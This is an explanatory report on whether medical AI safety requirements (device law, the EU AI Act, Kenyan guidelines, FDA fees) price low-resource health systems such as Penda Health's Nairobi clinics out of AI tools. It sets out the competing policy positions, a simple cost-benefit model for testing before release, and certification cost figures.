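# Do safety requirements price low-resource health systems out of AI?

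## What medical AI must pass before use, and who wants to use it

Medical AI is software that uses machine learning to help diagnose, treat or monitor patients. Regulators in most countries with device laws treat it as a medical device, so its maker must show that it is safe and that it works before selling it. The required documents, audits and studies cost about the same however many patients the software serves. Low-resource health systems (those short of money, staff, equipment or connectivity, mostly in low- and middle-income countries) offer a maker little revenue to cover that cost. Their clinicians are also the most likely to work without a specialist to consult.

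Penda Health, a social enterprise, runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then work under supervision for a year, according to Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). Kenya relies on clinical officers because doctors are scarce. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, according to Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, recalls a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but the AI tool displayed a yellow box advising her to check his heart.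 She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. One case isn't evidence about the average patient, but Njeri's team may see five or six patients an hour, so it makes sense that she wants the software.

The software is called AI Consult. Whenever a clinical officer completes a key field of the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, and moves on, the record system sends the notes, without the patient's identity, to GPT-4o, a large language model that OpenAI runs on its own servers. The model returns a colour and a reason. Green means no concern, yellow is advice the officer may ignore, and red is a pop-up the officer must acknowledge before continuing. Agweyu and colleagues put the model's fee at four US cents per patient.

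### Four kinds of requirement

Another clinic that wants something similar may face four separate kinds of requirement before it can use it with a patient. People debating "regulation" tend to treat the four as one.

Medical device law is the oldest of them. Software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment, so a step counter does not qualify. Leal, Kohan and Yap (2025), in *AI Governance in Health*, compared eight countries, including Zambia and the United States, and found that device rules were the main legal route for health AI. The Star (2026), a Kenyan newspaper, reported in April that Kenya's device authority, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, had published a guideline treating software as a medical device in its own right, where earlier rules had covered it only in general terms. The guideline's legal status is somewhat unclear, because two weeks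 later Ngugi (2026), in *Kenya Pushes Clinical-Level Oversight for AI Tools in Healthcare*, described the Board as still drafting.

Some places also regulate AI itself, mainly the European Union through its AI Act. Any AI device that needs an outside certifier under EU device law automatically counts as "high-risk" under the Act, so its maker must comply with both laws, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The Act's requirements include data governance, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 delayed these requirements for medical devices until 2 August 2028, according to Cooley, another law firm. The Act covers products sold in the EU or whose output people use there, so it does not bind a Nairobi clinic, but it may well affect what a maker with European customers builds. Kenya instead includes its AI requirements in its device guideline.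 Makers must show that their training data are representative, keep training and test data separate, and report accuracy, according to *Kenya tightens oversight of medical device software* (Ouma, 2026).

Donors and buyers also set conditions. A United Nations agency or a foundation paying for a tool can require a World Health Organization listing even where national law doesn't. These conditions matter because many health ministries lack the staff to judge AI tools and leave evaluation and purchasing decisions to outside partners, according to a Harvard team's contribution to PATH's *Global Learning Agenda on Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025). PATH, a global health non-profit, sponsored a trial of AI Consult.

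A careful health system also does its own testing. While introducing an early version of AI Consult, Penda drew 100 cases at random and had its quality team score the model's advice from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). The team gave 64 answers a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and could not assess one case because it lacked notes. It found nothing unsafe. This is only partly reassuring, because zero harmful answers in 99 is still compatible with a true rate of about 3 in 100, and Penda was evaluating its own tool. Before the next version went live, Penda's staff also red-teamed it, which means they deliberately tried to make it fail.

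Penda's study had approval from the Ministry of Health, the Digital Health Agency, Nairobi County and an ethics committee, among others. These approvals were for studying the tool, which is separate from permission to sell it. If Kenya repealed its device rules, a maker would save the price of registration, but the donor's conditions would still apply and Penda would still have 100 cases to read.

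### From risk class to certificate

The amount of proof device law requires depends on a product's risk class. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) sets classes from I to III, and its Rule 11 assigns software to them. The right-hand column below follows the Norwegian Medical Products Agency's *Classification of medical devices*.

| Class | Software in this class | Outside certifier? |
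|---|---|---|
| I | Anything not caught by the rows below | Generally no |
| IIa | Informs decisions on diagnosis or treatment, or monitors bodily processes | Yes |
| IIb | As IIa, but a decision could cause serious deterioration or surgery, or the software monitors vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger | Yes |
| III | As IIa, but a decision could cause death or irreversible harm | Yes |

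The maker picks the class by comparing the tool's intended purpose with the rules, and if several rules apply, the strictest applies. A tool like AI Consult informs decisions on diagnosis, so in Europe it would start at class IIa. But it comments on every patient, including very sick ones, so one could argue from the plain wording of the rules for IIb or even III. General-purpose tools all have this problem, because they cover dangerous cases as well as trivial ones.

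The European Commission has proposed rewording Rule 11 so that software with limited effect on patients is not placed in a high-risk class, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. The proposal is not yet law. Kenya's guideline already classifies software by its intended use, the significance of the information it gives and the severity of the condition. This approach comes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national authorities.

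Once the class is settled, the work goes roughly in this order:

1. The maker sets up a quality management system: documented procedures for designing, testing, releasing and monitoring its devices. The usual standard is ISO 13485. This comes first because everything later has to be produced under it.
2. Its staff compile a technical file. For software this covers the design, the hazards and what the maker has done about each, the test results, the security measures and a record of versions.
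3. The maker assembles clinical evidence that the output means something for real patients. Kenya's guideline accepts published literature, data on comparable technologies or new studies. New studies are the slow route.
4. An outside body examines the system and the file and, if satisfied, issues a certificate.

In the EU that outside body is a notified body, a private organisation authorised to certify medical devices and their makers. The maker pays it. In Kenya the Board does the review itself and charges fees based on the risk class. Having poor or few customers does not make any of the four steps much shorter.

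The duties continue after release with post-market monitoring, which means watching for harm and loss of accuracy in actual use. The Kenyan guideline requires makers to send the Board annual updates throughout the product's life. Monitoring is needed partly because of drift, a change in an AI tool's accuracy when patients, data or working conditions differ from those it was built on. A drug acts on much the same biology in Oslo and Kisumu, but an AI model's output depends on what people type into it, which varies with the diseases going round, note-taking habits and the tests a clinic can run.

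Developers also change software deliberately. Penda designed AI Consult so that its engineers could replace GPT-4o with a better or cheaper model, but a regulator may treat a new model as a new device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) eases this problem with "predetermined change control plans", in which it agrees in advance which changes a maker may make and how the maker will check them.

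### Why approval abroad is not enough

A national regulator decides which medical products may be sold or used in its country, but its authority and its certificates have no force beyond the border. Kenya Law's *The Pharmacy and Poisons (Registration of Health Products and Technologies) Rules* (2022) prohibits anyone from importing, making or selling a health product or technology in Kenya unless it is registered there. An applicant with a foreign approval attaches the certificate and its conditions to the Kenyan application. A foreign company must also appoint a local representative, so that the regulator has someone in the country it can hold responsible if things go wrong. Registration lasts five years, but the holder must apply to retain it and pay a fee every year. A maker who wants to sell in ten African countries must go through some version of this process in each one.

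The standard way to cut the repetition is reliance, in which a regulator uses another authority's assessment in place of some or all of its own review but keeps the final decision. The World Health Organization encourages this because regulators with few staff gain little by redoing work that a larger agency has already done. Muchangi (2025) reports that Kenya is to start relying on FDA decisions for some products by December 2026 under a health agreement with the United States. The agreement covers diagnostics and "other health-related innovations", which may or may not include software.

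Prequalification is a related service from the World Health Organization. It began in the 1980s as a guide for UNICEF's vaccine buyers and later expanded to medicines and diagnostics. The organisation checks whether a product performs well, meets quality standards and suits poorer countries, then lists it publicly. Donors consult the list when they buy, and regulators can rely on it when they approve products. *Do we need prequalification of AI as a medical device* (Mateen, Aryeetey and Darko, 2025) describes a short route for products that a recognised authority such as the FDA has already approved, and a full review for the rest. Each country must still authorise a listed product. In 2025, programs that read chest X-rays for tuberculosis became the first AI products to get a prequalification standard.

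Relying on another country's assessment works less well for AI than for pills. A pill is the same everywhere, but a model's accuracy in one hospital is only a rough guide to its accuracy in the next. This is the argument for local validation, which means testing a tool on the patients, equipment and languages of the place where it will be used. South Africa's regulator asked for this kind of evidence in its 2025 guidance on AI devices. In one such test, a controlled comparison by the Indian telemedicine group Intelehealth that PATH summarised, clinicians with AI help diagnosed more accurately and proposed more complete treatment plans than unaided colleagues. They did worse at recommending tests and referrals, apparently because some of the model's advice relied on facilities that rural India does not have, a problem that an assessment in a rich country would probably have missed.

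### Small open models

AI Consult depends on a steady internet connection and a company in San Francisco. A small open language model needs neither once it is installed. Anyone can download its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and run it on a modest computer or a phone.

The Harvard team surveyed more than 800 clinicians in 90 countries, 70 percent of them in Africa and Asia. Fewer than half had a computer at work and fewer than a fifth used electronic records, but over 90 percent used a smartphone for their job. Four in five were strongly interested in learning to use AI, though they belonged to a Harvard-run network for clinicians and may be more interested than most. PATH concludes that tools for low-resource settings have to work offline first. A Nigerian pilot dealt with poor connections another way, by putting GPT-4 behind a toll-free voice line that health workers could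 call from the most basic phone.

The same pilot shows the appeal of privacy. It stored clinical conversations on cloud systems run by outside partners, and this was followed by an argument over who controlled the data. In Kenya, a Board official told The Star that developers must show that data will stay in the country and not go to third parties. If the Board applies that requirement strictly, a model on the clinic's own machine has an advantage over one on a server abroad.

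Running cost gives a clinic network like Penda's only a modest reason to choose a small open model. At four cents a patient and about a thousand visits a day, Penda's model fee comes to about $15,000 a year across the whole network. A small open model has no fee per patient, but somebody still has to buy the devices, install the updates and fix what breaks. The saving matters more to a public clinic with no software budget, which can struggle to pay even a small recurring bill in dollars.

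### What it means to be priced out

Here, a health system is priced out when a tool that would do more good than harm is not offered or not used because of the cost of showing that it is safe. For example, a maker might not offer its tool in Kenya because registration would cost more than it could earn there. Or the maker might offer it, but a district hospital might decline because it cannot afford local validation.

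Many AI tools are absent from health systems for reasons other than the cost of meeting safety requirements. If a tool fails its tests and stays off the market, the requirements have worked as intended. Cheaper certification won't help a clinic that has no electricity. Tools can also enter use without meeting any requirements, which Mateen and colleagues say already happens in some countries. Nobody is priced out when this happens, but patients may be exposed to unmeasured risks.

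The phrase "whose benefit exceeds its harm" makes the definition hard to apply. No one knows whether a tool meets that condition in a given setting until it has been tested there, and the dispute is about the cost of that testing. A developer who says that safety rules are keeping a life-saving product out of rural clinics and a regulator who says that the rules have kept out only bad products are both assuming the result of a study that no one has done.

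## The main positions and where they disagree

People who write about medical AI in poorer countries disagree about how much proof a regulator should demand before release, and about what a tool must outperform. Hardly any of them want to abolish safety requirements. The camps overlap. For example, Ricardo Baptista Leite, who runs HealthAI, a Geneva non-profit that helps governments regulate medical AI, contributed to a paper arguing that governments are too cautious about it.

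### The case that requirements cost lives

*The Risk of Standing Still* (2026), published by the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former British prime minister, begins with the harm patients suffer now. About 8 million people in low- and middle-income countries die each year of conditions that timely, good care could have treated. Kenya has 240 radiologists for more than 56 million people, and would need over 5,000 to match the average ratio in OECD countries. The Institute argues that training cannot close this gap within a generation, so a regulator who holds back a useful tool leaves patients with illnesses it would have caught.

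The Institute accuses regulators of two distortions. One, the "comparative distortion", is that they study the harm a new tool might do and pay much less attention to the harm of waiting. Doctors usually weigh both harms. For example, they give chemotherapy, which is toxic, because untreated cancer is worse. Officials have a political reason to focus on the harm from new tools, since the public will blame them if an AI tool misdiagnoses a patient but probably won't if nobody diagnoses the patient at all. Delay also doesn't keep AI out of medicine, because patients ask consumer chatbots for advice and some clinicians use new tools without any formal oversight.

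The "proportionality distortion" occurs when products with unequal risks receive similar scrutiny. A medication-dispensing robot, a remote rehabilitation tool and an autonomous triage system may face comparable reviews even though they fail in very different ways. Slow reviews of low-risk software, such as appointment scheduling, also take reviewers' attention away from dangerous software.

The Institute proposes that regulators judge a tool against the care patients get now, demand more proof for riskier uses, and shift effort from before release to after it. It argues that if a tool can safely improve on existing care, imperfect adaptation to local conditions shouldn't automatically block it. It also urges governments to pursue high-impact tools even when they carry more risk, based partly on a chart that scores uses of AI by risk and impact. It denies wanting a different standard of safety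 for poor countries.

The paper makes a convincing point about political incentives but gives little evidence that regulation is causing the harm. The 8 million deaths come from poor or missing care, and nobody knows how many of them a regulator's delay caused. The paper doesn't name a tool that device rules kept out of a poor country. One of its examples of AI reaching people the existing system couldn't is a sepsis alarm that cut hospital deaths by 17 percent in San Diego, a city with no shortage of doctors. The complaint about appointment software also seems misplaced, since device law doesn't normally cover it.

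Prince, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health*, reach a similar conclusion from human rights law. The main treaty on the right to health requires states to move towards the "highest attainable standard" of health as fast as their resources allow. Vaccines raised the attainable standard, and so raised what states owe their people. If AI does the same, a state needs a good reason to restrict it. Prince and colleagues criticise the EU AI Act for cataloguing possible harms without weighing benefits against them. This criticism applies more to the Act than to EU regulation as a whole, because EU device law also applies and requires makers to weigh risks against benefits to the patient. The duty they describe also depends on evidence that a tool improves population health over the status quo, so the argument is hard to use for an untested tool. They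 concede that much of their analysis applies to rich countries.

Mugalula (2025), a legal scholar, makes an economic version of the case in *Regulation of artificial intelligence in Uganda’s healthcare*. The EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to run quality management systems, keep documentation and undergo conformity assessment. Mugalula expects these duties to drive some developers out of the market and discourage others from entering. Those who remain would face less competition and could charge more. In Uganda, where a night in a private hospital costs about a quarter of the average monthly income, higher prices would make the tools unaffordable for the rural patients who need them most.

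The Act doesn't bind a Ugandan clinic, so it could affect one only if Uganda copies the Act or if makers with European customers pass on their costs. Mugalula thinks copying is a real danger because governments with few resources often adopt global templates, but offers legal analysis and no data on prices or makers leaving the market. But Mugalula also argues that a system that is low-risk with steady power and internet can become dangerous in a rural clinic with neither, so a European risk class may be too lenient for Uganda. Mugalula wants broad principles on the British model, combined with human rights law, and assumes some regulation is needed.

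### The case that weak requirements fail poor patients

Leite set out the opposing view in HealthAI's *G7 France*, a statement for the 2026 summit at Évian. He argued that AI spreads through a health system only if people trust it, because regulators need confidence to assess a tool, clinicians to use it and the public to accept it. He added that weak governance slows adoption. A year earlier, in Devex's *No health reform without better AI governance*, he called fixing governance "a prerequisite" for countries to benefit fully. On this view, a safety requirement helps move a tool from a pilot into national use, and a country that drops it may end up with less AI in its clinics.

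This is plausible. A clinical officer who can't judge a model may ignore good advice or follow bad advice, and a health ministry would be unwise to sign a national contract on a vendor's word. But Leite gives no example of a country where stricter rules sped up adoption, and HealthAI is asking G7 governments to fund the kind of work it does.

People who pay for these tools make a more practical version of the argument. Brey, Gitau and colleagues (2026), in *Equity by design in artificial intelligence for primary care*, include two employees of the Gates Foundation, a large funder of global health. They propose five tests and say that failing any one should slow a tool's expansion:

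- It helps the clinician at the hardest moment of the job, for example in spotting danger signs.
- It picks up patients whom fragmented records miss.
- Its evidence comes from ordinary clinics, with their poor connections and missing diagnostics.
- People can review its decisions and correct them.
- It protects health workers instead of shifting liability onto them.

Some insist on safety requirements before expansion because models can be least safe where need is greatest. The data used to build them under-represent poorer populations and their languages. A rural nurse who sees more than 70 patients a day also has little time to catch the software's mistakes. A tool might raise diagnostic scores but lengthen consultations or produce needless referrals, which a test of accuracy alone would miss. Brey and colleagues want safety specified by makers in advance, "not retrofitted after harm".

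Gross and Geiger (2026), in *No Digital Omnibus!*, think EU law offers poorer countries a stable framework that they could adapt for much of their own regulation. These countries depend on imported technology, mainly from the United States and China, whose governments regulate it lightly. EU law can also reach them through the "Brussels effect", the tendency of EU rules to shape products and laws outside Europe. Gross and Geiger were therefore alarmed by the Digital Omnibus, a European Commission package that loosens the EU's digital rules. The package delayed the AI Act's duties for medical devices until 2028.

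They don't ask what compliance would cost a small developer or a regulator with a handful of staff, though the burden on developers is one of Mugalula's objections to the Act. They also concede that, according to critics, many generative AI systems in healthcare already fall outside the Act's high-risk class. The harms they describe are mostly badly paid data work, data centres' use of water and companies moving data collection to poorer countries. These harms are serious, but none of them involves an unregulated tool injuring a patient.

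### A lower standard for the poor?

The moral objection to easing requirements is that poor patients would get untested tools while rich patients got tested ones. Kempt, Freyer and Nagel (2022), in *Justice and the normative standards of explainability in healthcare*, examine this through explainability, meaning how far a system can give reasons for its advice. Developers mostly build decision-support software for places with plenty of experts, so people expect it to be at least as explainable as an expert's own decision. Where experts are scarce, it can be tempting to accept less explainability so that patients get at least some care. Kempt and colleagues defend a standard relative to local conditions. According to the summary in a systematic review, *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, wider access may justify local standards until access to experts is equal.

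The weak point in the case for relying on AI until access to care is equal is that no one has set a date for equal access, and a government with a cheap AI service in its villages may feel less pressure to send doctors there. In *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials*, Nichol, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found the same worry in a panel of 14 experts asked about a US trial of software that screens young people with diabetes for eye disease. Panellists feared "tiers of care", in which richer groups can see a specialist and poorer groups get only the software.

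Prince and colleagues think a slight loss of quality can be justified if many more people gain care that is good enough and the public has a real say in the trade-off. They add that a better average isn't sufficient if the people who end up worse off come mainly from already disadvantaged groups.

Much of this dispute conflates how much a tool must improve care with how strong the evidence of improvement must be. Regulators in Norway and Uganda could both require that a tool improve on existing care, yet reach different verdicts on the same product because existing care differs. That does not seem unjust. It would be different if Uganda accepted weaker evidence of improvement, because Ugandan patients would then carry a risk from which Norwegians are protected. Companies could exploit this difference in evidence standards. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, a paper on legal liability, describes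 how developers might release high-risk diagnostic models where oversight is limited and leave patients there to bear the consequences of errors. It also warns that exporting rich countries' liability standards unchanged could reduce access where doctors are scarcest.

### The case that the requirements are the wrong kind

Regulators certify a product at one point in time, usually using data from somewhere else. Some researchers think this is the real problem, and that debates over how strict approval should be miss it. *Validation is not enough*, which analyzed clinical AI systems in real use over time, found that performance got worse after release even when nobody had updated the model. It concludes that a successful validation is good evidence only under certain conditions and for a limited time.

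Where a model is used matters as much as when. Epic, a US maker of health-record software, sells a model that predicts sepsis. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that when outside researchers tested it, the model rated a patient who developed sepsis as higher risk than one who didn't only 63 percent of the time. Guessing would achieve 50 percent, and the advertised figure was far higher than 63.

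Approval doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked a tool on patients, either. *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* cites a study of 521 AI devices approved by the FDA, which found that more than 40 percent lacked clinical validation data. The paper proposes evaluating systems while clinicians are using them, so that the study can follow a model as it changes.

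*From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* describes what the alternative would involve for hospitals. A hospital buys a broadly trained product and tests it on its own images before using it. If necessary, its staff adjust the threshold, the score above which the software flags an image as suspicious. They keep monitoring the results. A hospital with many tuberculosis patients and one with few could reasonably choose different thresholds for the same program.

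This position gives the best account of how AI tools fail, but it could make the cost problem worse, because every hospital has to pay for local testing, whereas the maker pays for a certificate once per market. Even in the United States, only 61 percent of 2,425 hospitals using predictive models checked their accuracy locally, and 44 percent checked them for bias, according to *Moving beyond the benchmarks*. Rural hospitals and those serving deprived areas were less likely to run these checks than rich ones. If those hospitals struggle to test locally, a district hospital in Uganda is unlikely to manage it alone.

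### Better than what?

All three camps need to decide what the tool should be compared with. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a clinical officer makes a serious mistake in 20 of every 100 visits and a specialist would do so in 5. A tool that brings the officer down to 15 would spare five patients in every hundred a serious mistake, but it would fail if the standard were the specialist. Holding the tool to that standard makes sense only if patients are likely to get a specialist. Nichol's panel split on this. Several experts stressed comparison with an eye specialist, while a few thought a tool could be valuable without matching one.

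At the other extreme, Vota (2025) argues in *When Does NOT Using AI in LMIC Healthcare Become Unethical?* that the real alternative to AI-assisted care in many poor settings is no care at all, so withholding the technology will soon be as indefensible as denying any other life-saving treatment. The Tony Blair Institute makes the milder claim that the alternative is often either no care or a community health worker with minimal diagnostic support.

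No care is the wrong comparison for a tool like AI Consult, because a clinician is already seeing the patient. Such patients are common. Agweyu and colleagues report that in poorer countries, 60 percent of deaths from treatable conditions occur among people who had already reached the health system. If the hypothetical tool above raised the officer's mistakes from 20 to 25, it would be hurting people, even though it might still look good compared with no care. Chris Zielinski, a reader of Vota's article, wrote that somebody has to answer for the machine's errors, and asked, if that means having a physician present, "what is the staffing benefit?"

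Comparing AI with no care is fair in some cases, such as when no radiologist would ever have read a man's chest X-ray. Even then, AI still has to meet some standard, because a false all-clear may stop him from travelling to a hospital he would otherwise have reached. Prince and colleagues, who favour wider use of AI, note that poor care can be worse than none.

The right default is to compare an AI tool with the care patients receive now. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* gives a testable version of this standard, in which a clinician must perform better with the AI than without it. The tool should also be compared with whatever else the money could buy. *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence for Public Health Systems in Africa*, a review, recommends weighing AI against expanding proven, simpler measures. Text messages, for example, reach most phone owners and need far less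 equipment.

Adopting this standard won't necessarily make evaluation cheaper, though the Institute's argument can give that impression. A maker can compare its software with expert answers in an office, using stored cases. Comparing it with present care requires measuring how well clinics perform with and without the tool, and in much of the world nobody has good figures for how well they perform now.

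### When is it worth testing first?

A simple model shows what the disagreement depends on. A tool is either good or bad, and nobody yet knows which. Let p be the chance that it is good, B the benefit per month if it is, and h the harm per month if it is bad. Testing takes T months and costs C. If the health system skips the test, a bad tool stays in use for D months before someone notices and withdraws it. B, h and C are all in dollars so that they can be compared, which requires putting a dollar value on health.

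Say a good tool stays useful for L months. Releasing it at once is worth, on average, pBL − (1 − p)hD. Testing first is worth pB(L − T) − C, because a good tool arrives T months late and a bad one never reaches patients. Subtract one from the other, and L drops out. Testing first is better when

(1 − p)hD > pBT + C

The left side is the expected harm from releasing a bad tool. The right side is pBT, the benefit patients lose by waiting for a good tool, plus the cost of the test. The Tony Blair Institute's comparative distortion amounts to leaving out pBT.

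In this illustration, p is 0.7, a good tool adds $1 worth of health per visit, and a bad one destroys $2 worth. The test takes six months and costs $200,000. Penda's network would be close to the case in the first row.

| Visits per month | Cost of testing first | Expected harm if a bad tool lasts 3 months | 12 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | $326,000 | $54,000 | $216,000 | $648,000 |
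| 100,000 | $620,000 | $180,000 | $720,000 | $2.16 million |
| 1,000,000 | $4.4 million | $1.8 million | $7.2 million | $21.6 million |

In the 12-month column, the smallest network does better by releasing first, and the two larger ones do better by testing. B and h grow with the number of patients, but C stays at $200,000, so it makes up most of the cost of testing in the first row and under 5 percent in the last.

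The better choice also depends on how quickly staff catch a bad tool and on p. If they catch it within three months, releasing first is better at all three network sizes, even if the test is free. With a free test, the two options break even at seven months. If a bad tool survives for three years, testing first is better at every size. If bad tools last 12 months, releasing first is better at every size when p is 0.9, but testing first is better even in the smallest network when p is 0.5. Two reasonable people can therefore agree on the framework and still disagree about a product because one is more optimistic about it.

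The model also shows how a district could be priced out. Suppose a district has 2,000 visits a month and a tool that stays useful for three years. If it had to pay for the test alone, it would spend $200,000 for an expected benefit of $42,000, so it would go without the tool. Releasing the tool untested would bring an expected gain of $36,000 if staff would spot a bad tool within a year, but only about $7,000 if nobody noticed for the full three years. Testing first is better if fifty such districts share one test, as the second row of the table shows, provided that a result in one district holds in the other forty-nine.

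The model's most important weakness is that it treats D as a known number. *The history of state preemption and medical device regulation* warns that small and rural US hospitals may lack the expertise, data and infrastructure to monitor AI, which makes harm hard to detect and correct. A missed diagnosis in a clinic without follow-up may never enter any record. Post-market monitoring can't replace testing in a place that has no monitoring. C weighs most heavily against testing in small, poor health systems, but D is probably also longest there, which weighs in favour of testing.

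Lost trust doesn't fit the formula well either. If a bad tool causes a scandal, patients and clinicians may reject the next good one, and withdrawing the bad tool quickly won't undo this. HealthAI in effect argues that this extra harm is large. The model is also based on the assumption that the test is always right and that a good tool stays good. In practice, some bad tools pass and some good ones get worse over time, so D matters even after a careful trial.

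The sums leave out who gains and who pays. They add everyone together, so a tool could show a net benefit while harming speakers of a minority language. The maker also often pays the cost of testing (C), while patients receive the benefit (B). Because the maker compares that cost with its likely sales, it may abandon a market where the test would have been well worth it for the country.

A health system can also start in a few clinics, measure what happens and expand if the results are good, which keeps the number of exposed patients low while p is uncertain. This is usually better than either option in the formula, waiting or releasing everywhere, and it is close to what advocates of evaluation during use propose. It still requires somebody to collect the data and somebody with the power to stop the rollout.

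### The facts in dispute

Most of what separates the camps is empirical:

- How large are certification and testing costs compared with what a maker can earn in a small, poor market? Mugalula's prediction depends on developers actually leaving or staying away.
- How often do these tools help? Of 86 randomised trials of AI in clinical practice between 2018 and 2023, only four took place in low- and middle-income countries, according to *Beyond the algorithm*. The African review found no randomised evaluation on the continent showing that an AI tool had improved patients' health. This doesn't show that the tools fail, but it makes a confident p of 0.9 hard to defend.
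- How long does a bad tool stay in use in a clinic with few staff and poor records?
- How well does a result from one country or hospital predict the result in another? If it predicts well, many buyers can share one evaluation. If it predicts badly, each has to pay for its own.
- Do requirements slow adoption or speed it up? If the Tony Blair Institute is right, lightly regulated countries should have more useful AI in their clinics than similar countries with strict rules, and if HealthAI is right they should have less. A simple comparison of countries won't settle this, because, as the Institute itself says, electricity, data, money and trained staff also hold adoption back.

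## What certification costs and who can bear it

Mugalula predicts that compliance duties will keep developers out of markets like Uganda's. Whether they do depends largely on how much compliance costs. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) drew on two surveys of certification costs. In one, European makers estimated everything they had spent to get a certificate, including technical documents, clinical data, staff time and fees. In the other, notified bodies reported only the fees they charged.

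A maker may need both a quality-system certificate, which covers its quality management system, and a product certificate, which covers a particular device. In the table, "first" means a newly issued certificate and "latest" means the most recent version. The number in brackets is how many makers answered.

| Average | Quality-system certificate | Product certificate |
|---|---|---|
| First, full cost | €641,878 (25) | €616,981 (14) |
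| First, fees only | €43,417 | €75,532 |
| Latest, full cost | €882,988 (56) | €385,617 (33) |
| Latest, fees only | €48,968 | €68,309 |
| Yearly upkeep, full cost | €73,244 (51) | €48,503 (31) |
| Yearly upkeep, fees only | €23,469 | €16,571 |

Makers also estimate that a clinical evaluation, the written case that a device is safe and works on patients, costs from roughly €30,000 for reusable surgical instruments to roughly €250,000 for class III devices. A clinical investigation, which is a new study on patients, tends to cost more, but the Commission could not get figures for it. The missing figures matter because a new kind of AI tool with no published evidence behind it may well need such a study.

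### How far to trust the averages

With so few firms answering, one unusual reply can distort an average. In the Commission's example from the parallel EU law on laboratory tests, five makers reported an average of €1.2 million for a first quality-system certificate, but one of them had spent €5.5 million on a certificate covering many devices. Without that firm, the average was about €132,000. The averages in the table above could include similar cases. If one of the 25 makers behind the €641,878 figure had spent €5.5 million, the other 24 would have averaged about €439,000.

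The averages also mix every type of device, from hip implants to apps. A software company has no factory or sterile packaging to document, so its costs may be lower than average. A start-up's costs are probably lower too, since large manufacturers paid 165 percent more than small and medium-sized ones for their latest quality-system certificate. The Commission couldn't tell whether the difference was due to company size itself or to large firms making riskier devices.

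The costs of the two certificates add up to about €1.26 million, but this total probably counts some work twice. A maker whose engineers spent a year writing one technical file could have included their salaries in both costs.

A fairly simple AI tool may not need both certificates. Product certificates are mainly for higher-risk devices. In class IIa, where a tool like AI Consult would start, a notified body can cover the product under the quality-system certificate by checking a sample of the technical documentation. The Commission adds that class IIa makers can use a simpler certification based on quality assurance. This route leads to a production-quality certificate, and seven makers reported an average cost of €188,524 for their latest one. Certifying a modest piece of software in Europe could therefore plausibly cost from under €200,000 to over €1 million, before any new study on patients.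 Even the low end is more than ten years of Penda's model fees.

### Why fees are the minor part

Notified bodies' fees make up about 7 percent of the full cost of a first quality-system certificate and 12 percent of the cost of a first product certificate. These percentages are rough because the two surveys asked different organisations about different sets of certificates. Fees make up about a third of the yearly upkeep. Most of the rest pays for engineers who write the technical file, clinicians who assemble the evidence, and someone to run the quality system.

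An American budget shows a similar pattern. In *Beyond Ethics*, Unnikrishnan, Guerra Adames and colleagues (2025) interviewed managers and executives at start-ups that had brought imaging AI through the FDA, then drew up an illustrative $3.44 million budget for a program that screens photographs of the eye for diabetic damage. Clinical validation at ten or more sites accounts for $1.3 million, building the algorithm for $1.06 million, regulatory documents and reports for $375,000, and data, monitoring and deployment for the remaining $705,000. The FDA's standard fee for the cheapest of its main application routes would add less than 1 percent to the total.

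The same budget lists the cost of making the program fit for more kinds of patient. Data from Africa and Asia would cost another $125,000, and including under-served populations in the trial another $150,000. Unnikrishnan and colleagues put the total for all the additions at $770,000, but their line items add up to $1.07 million, or 31 percent more than the basic budget. They argue that the spending would pay for itself by opening new markets. That seems more plausible for a company selling to American hospitals with mixed populations than for one whose new customers would be district clinics in Malawi.

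Abolishing certification shouldn't save the $1.3 million for validation, because a careful maker would want to know whether its program misses eye disease even if no regulator asked. Some of what makers report as the cost of compliance is the cost of finding out whether the product works. If the maker doesn't pay for that, a hospital or donor must, or the testing won't be done.

### What the United States charges

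US fees matter to makers in poorer countries because an FDA decision may shorten national registration, as Kenya plans for some products, or World Health Organization prequalification. The FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* page lists these fees for the year from October 2026 to September 2027:

| | Standard | Small business |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k), for a device similar to one already on the US market | $28,653 | $7,163 |
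| De Novo, for a new type of device with low to moderate risk | $191,020 | $47,755 |
| Premarket approval, for the riskiest devices | $636,732 | $159,183 |
| Registration, every year | $13,785 | $13,785 |

A small firm with a 510(k) pays nearly twice as much for one year's registration as for the review. At the current rate, five years of registration would cost about $69,000. The FDA may waive the registration fee for a small business in financial hardship, but not in the first year. The registration fee rose 21 percent from the previous year, while the 510(k) fee rose 10 percent.

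Foreign firms may soon lose this help. The FDA and the device industry have negotiated a new fee agreement for 2028 to 2032, and MedTech Dive, a trade news site, reports that it would limit small-business fee waivers to US companies and raise registration fees for foreign ones. The FDA says inspections and imports involving foreign firms cost it more. It plans to send the agreement to Congress in January 2027, and Congress would need to act by September. If the limit also covers the reduced application fees, a start-up in Nairobi filing a 510(k) would pay four times as much as now. That is still little compared with the cost of validation, but a few tens of thousands of dollars might deter a firm that has no American customers and would be filing only to make approval easier at home.

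### Should small makers pay less?

The EU may instead lower fees for smaller firms. In December 2025 the Commission proposed that notified bodies halve them for micro-enterprises (roughly, firms with fewer than ten staff) and cut them by a quarter for small enterprises. Both groups could also wait to pay until the assessment was complete.

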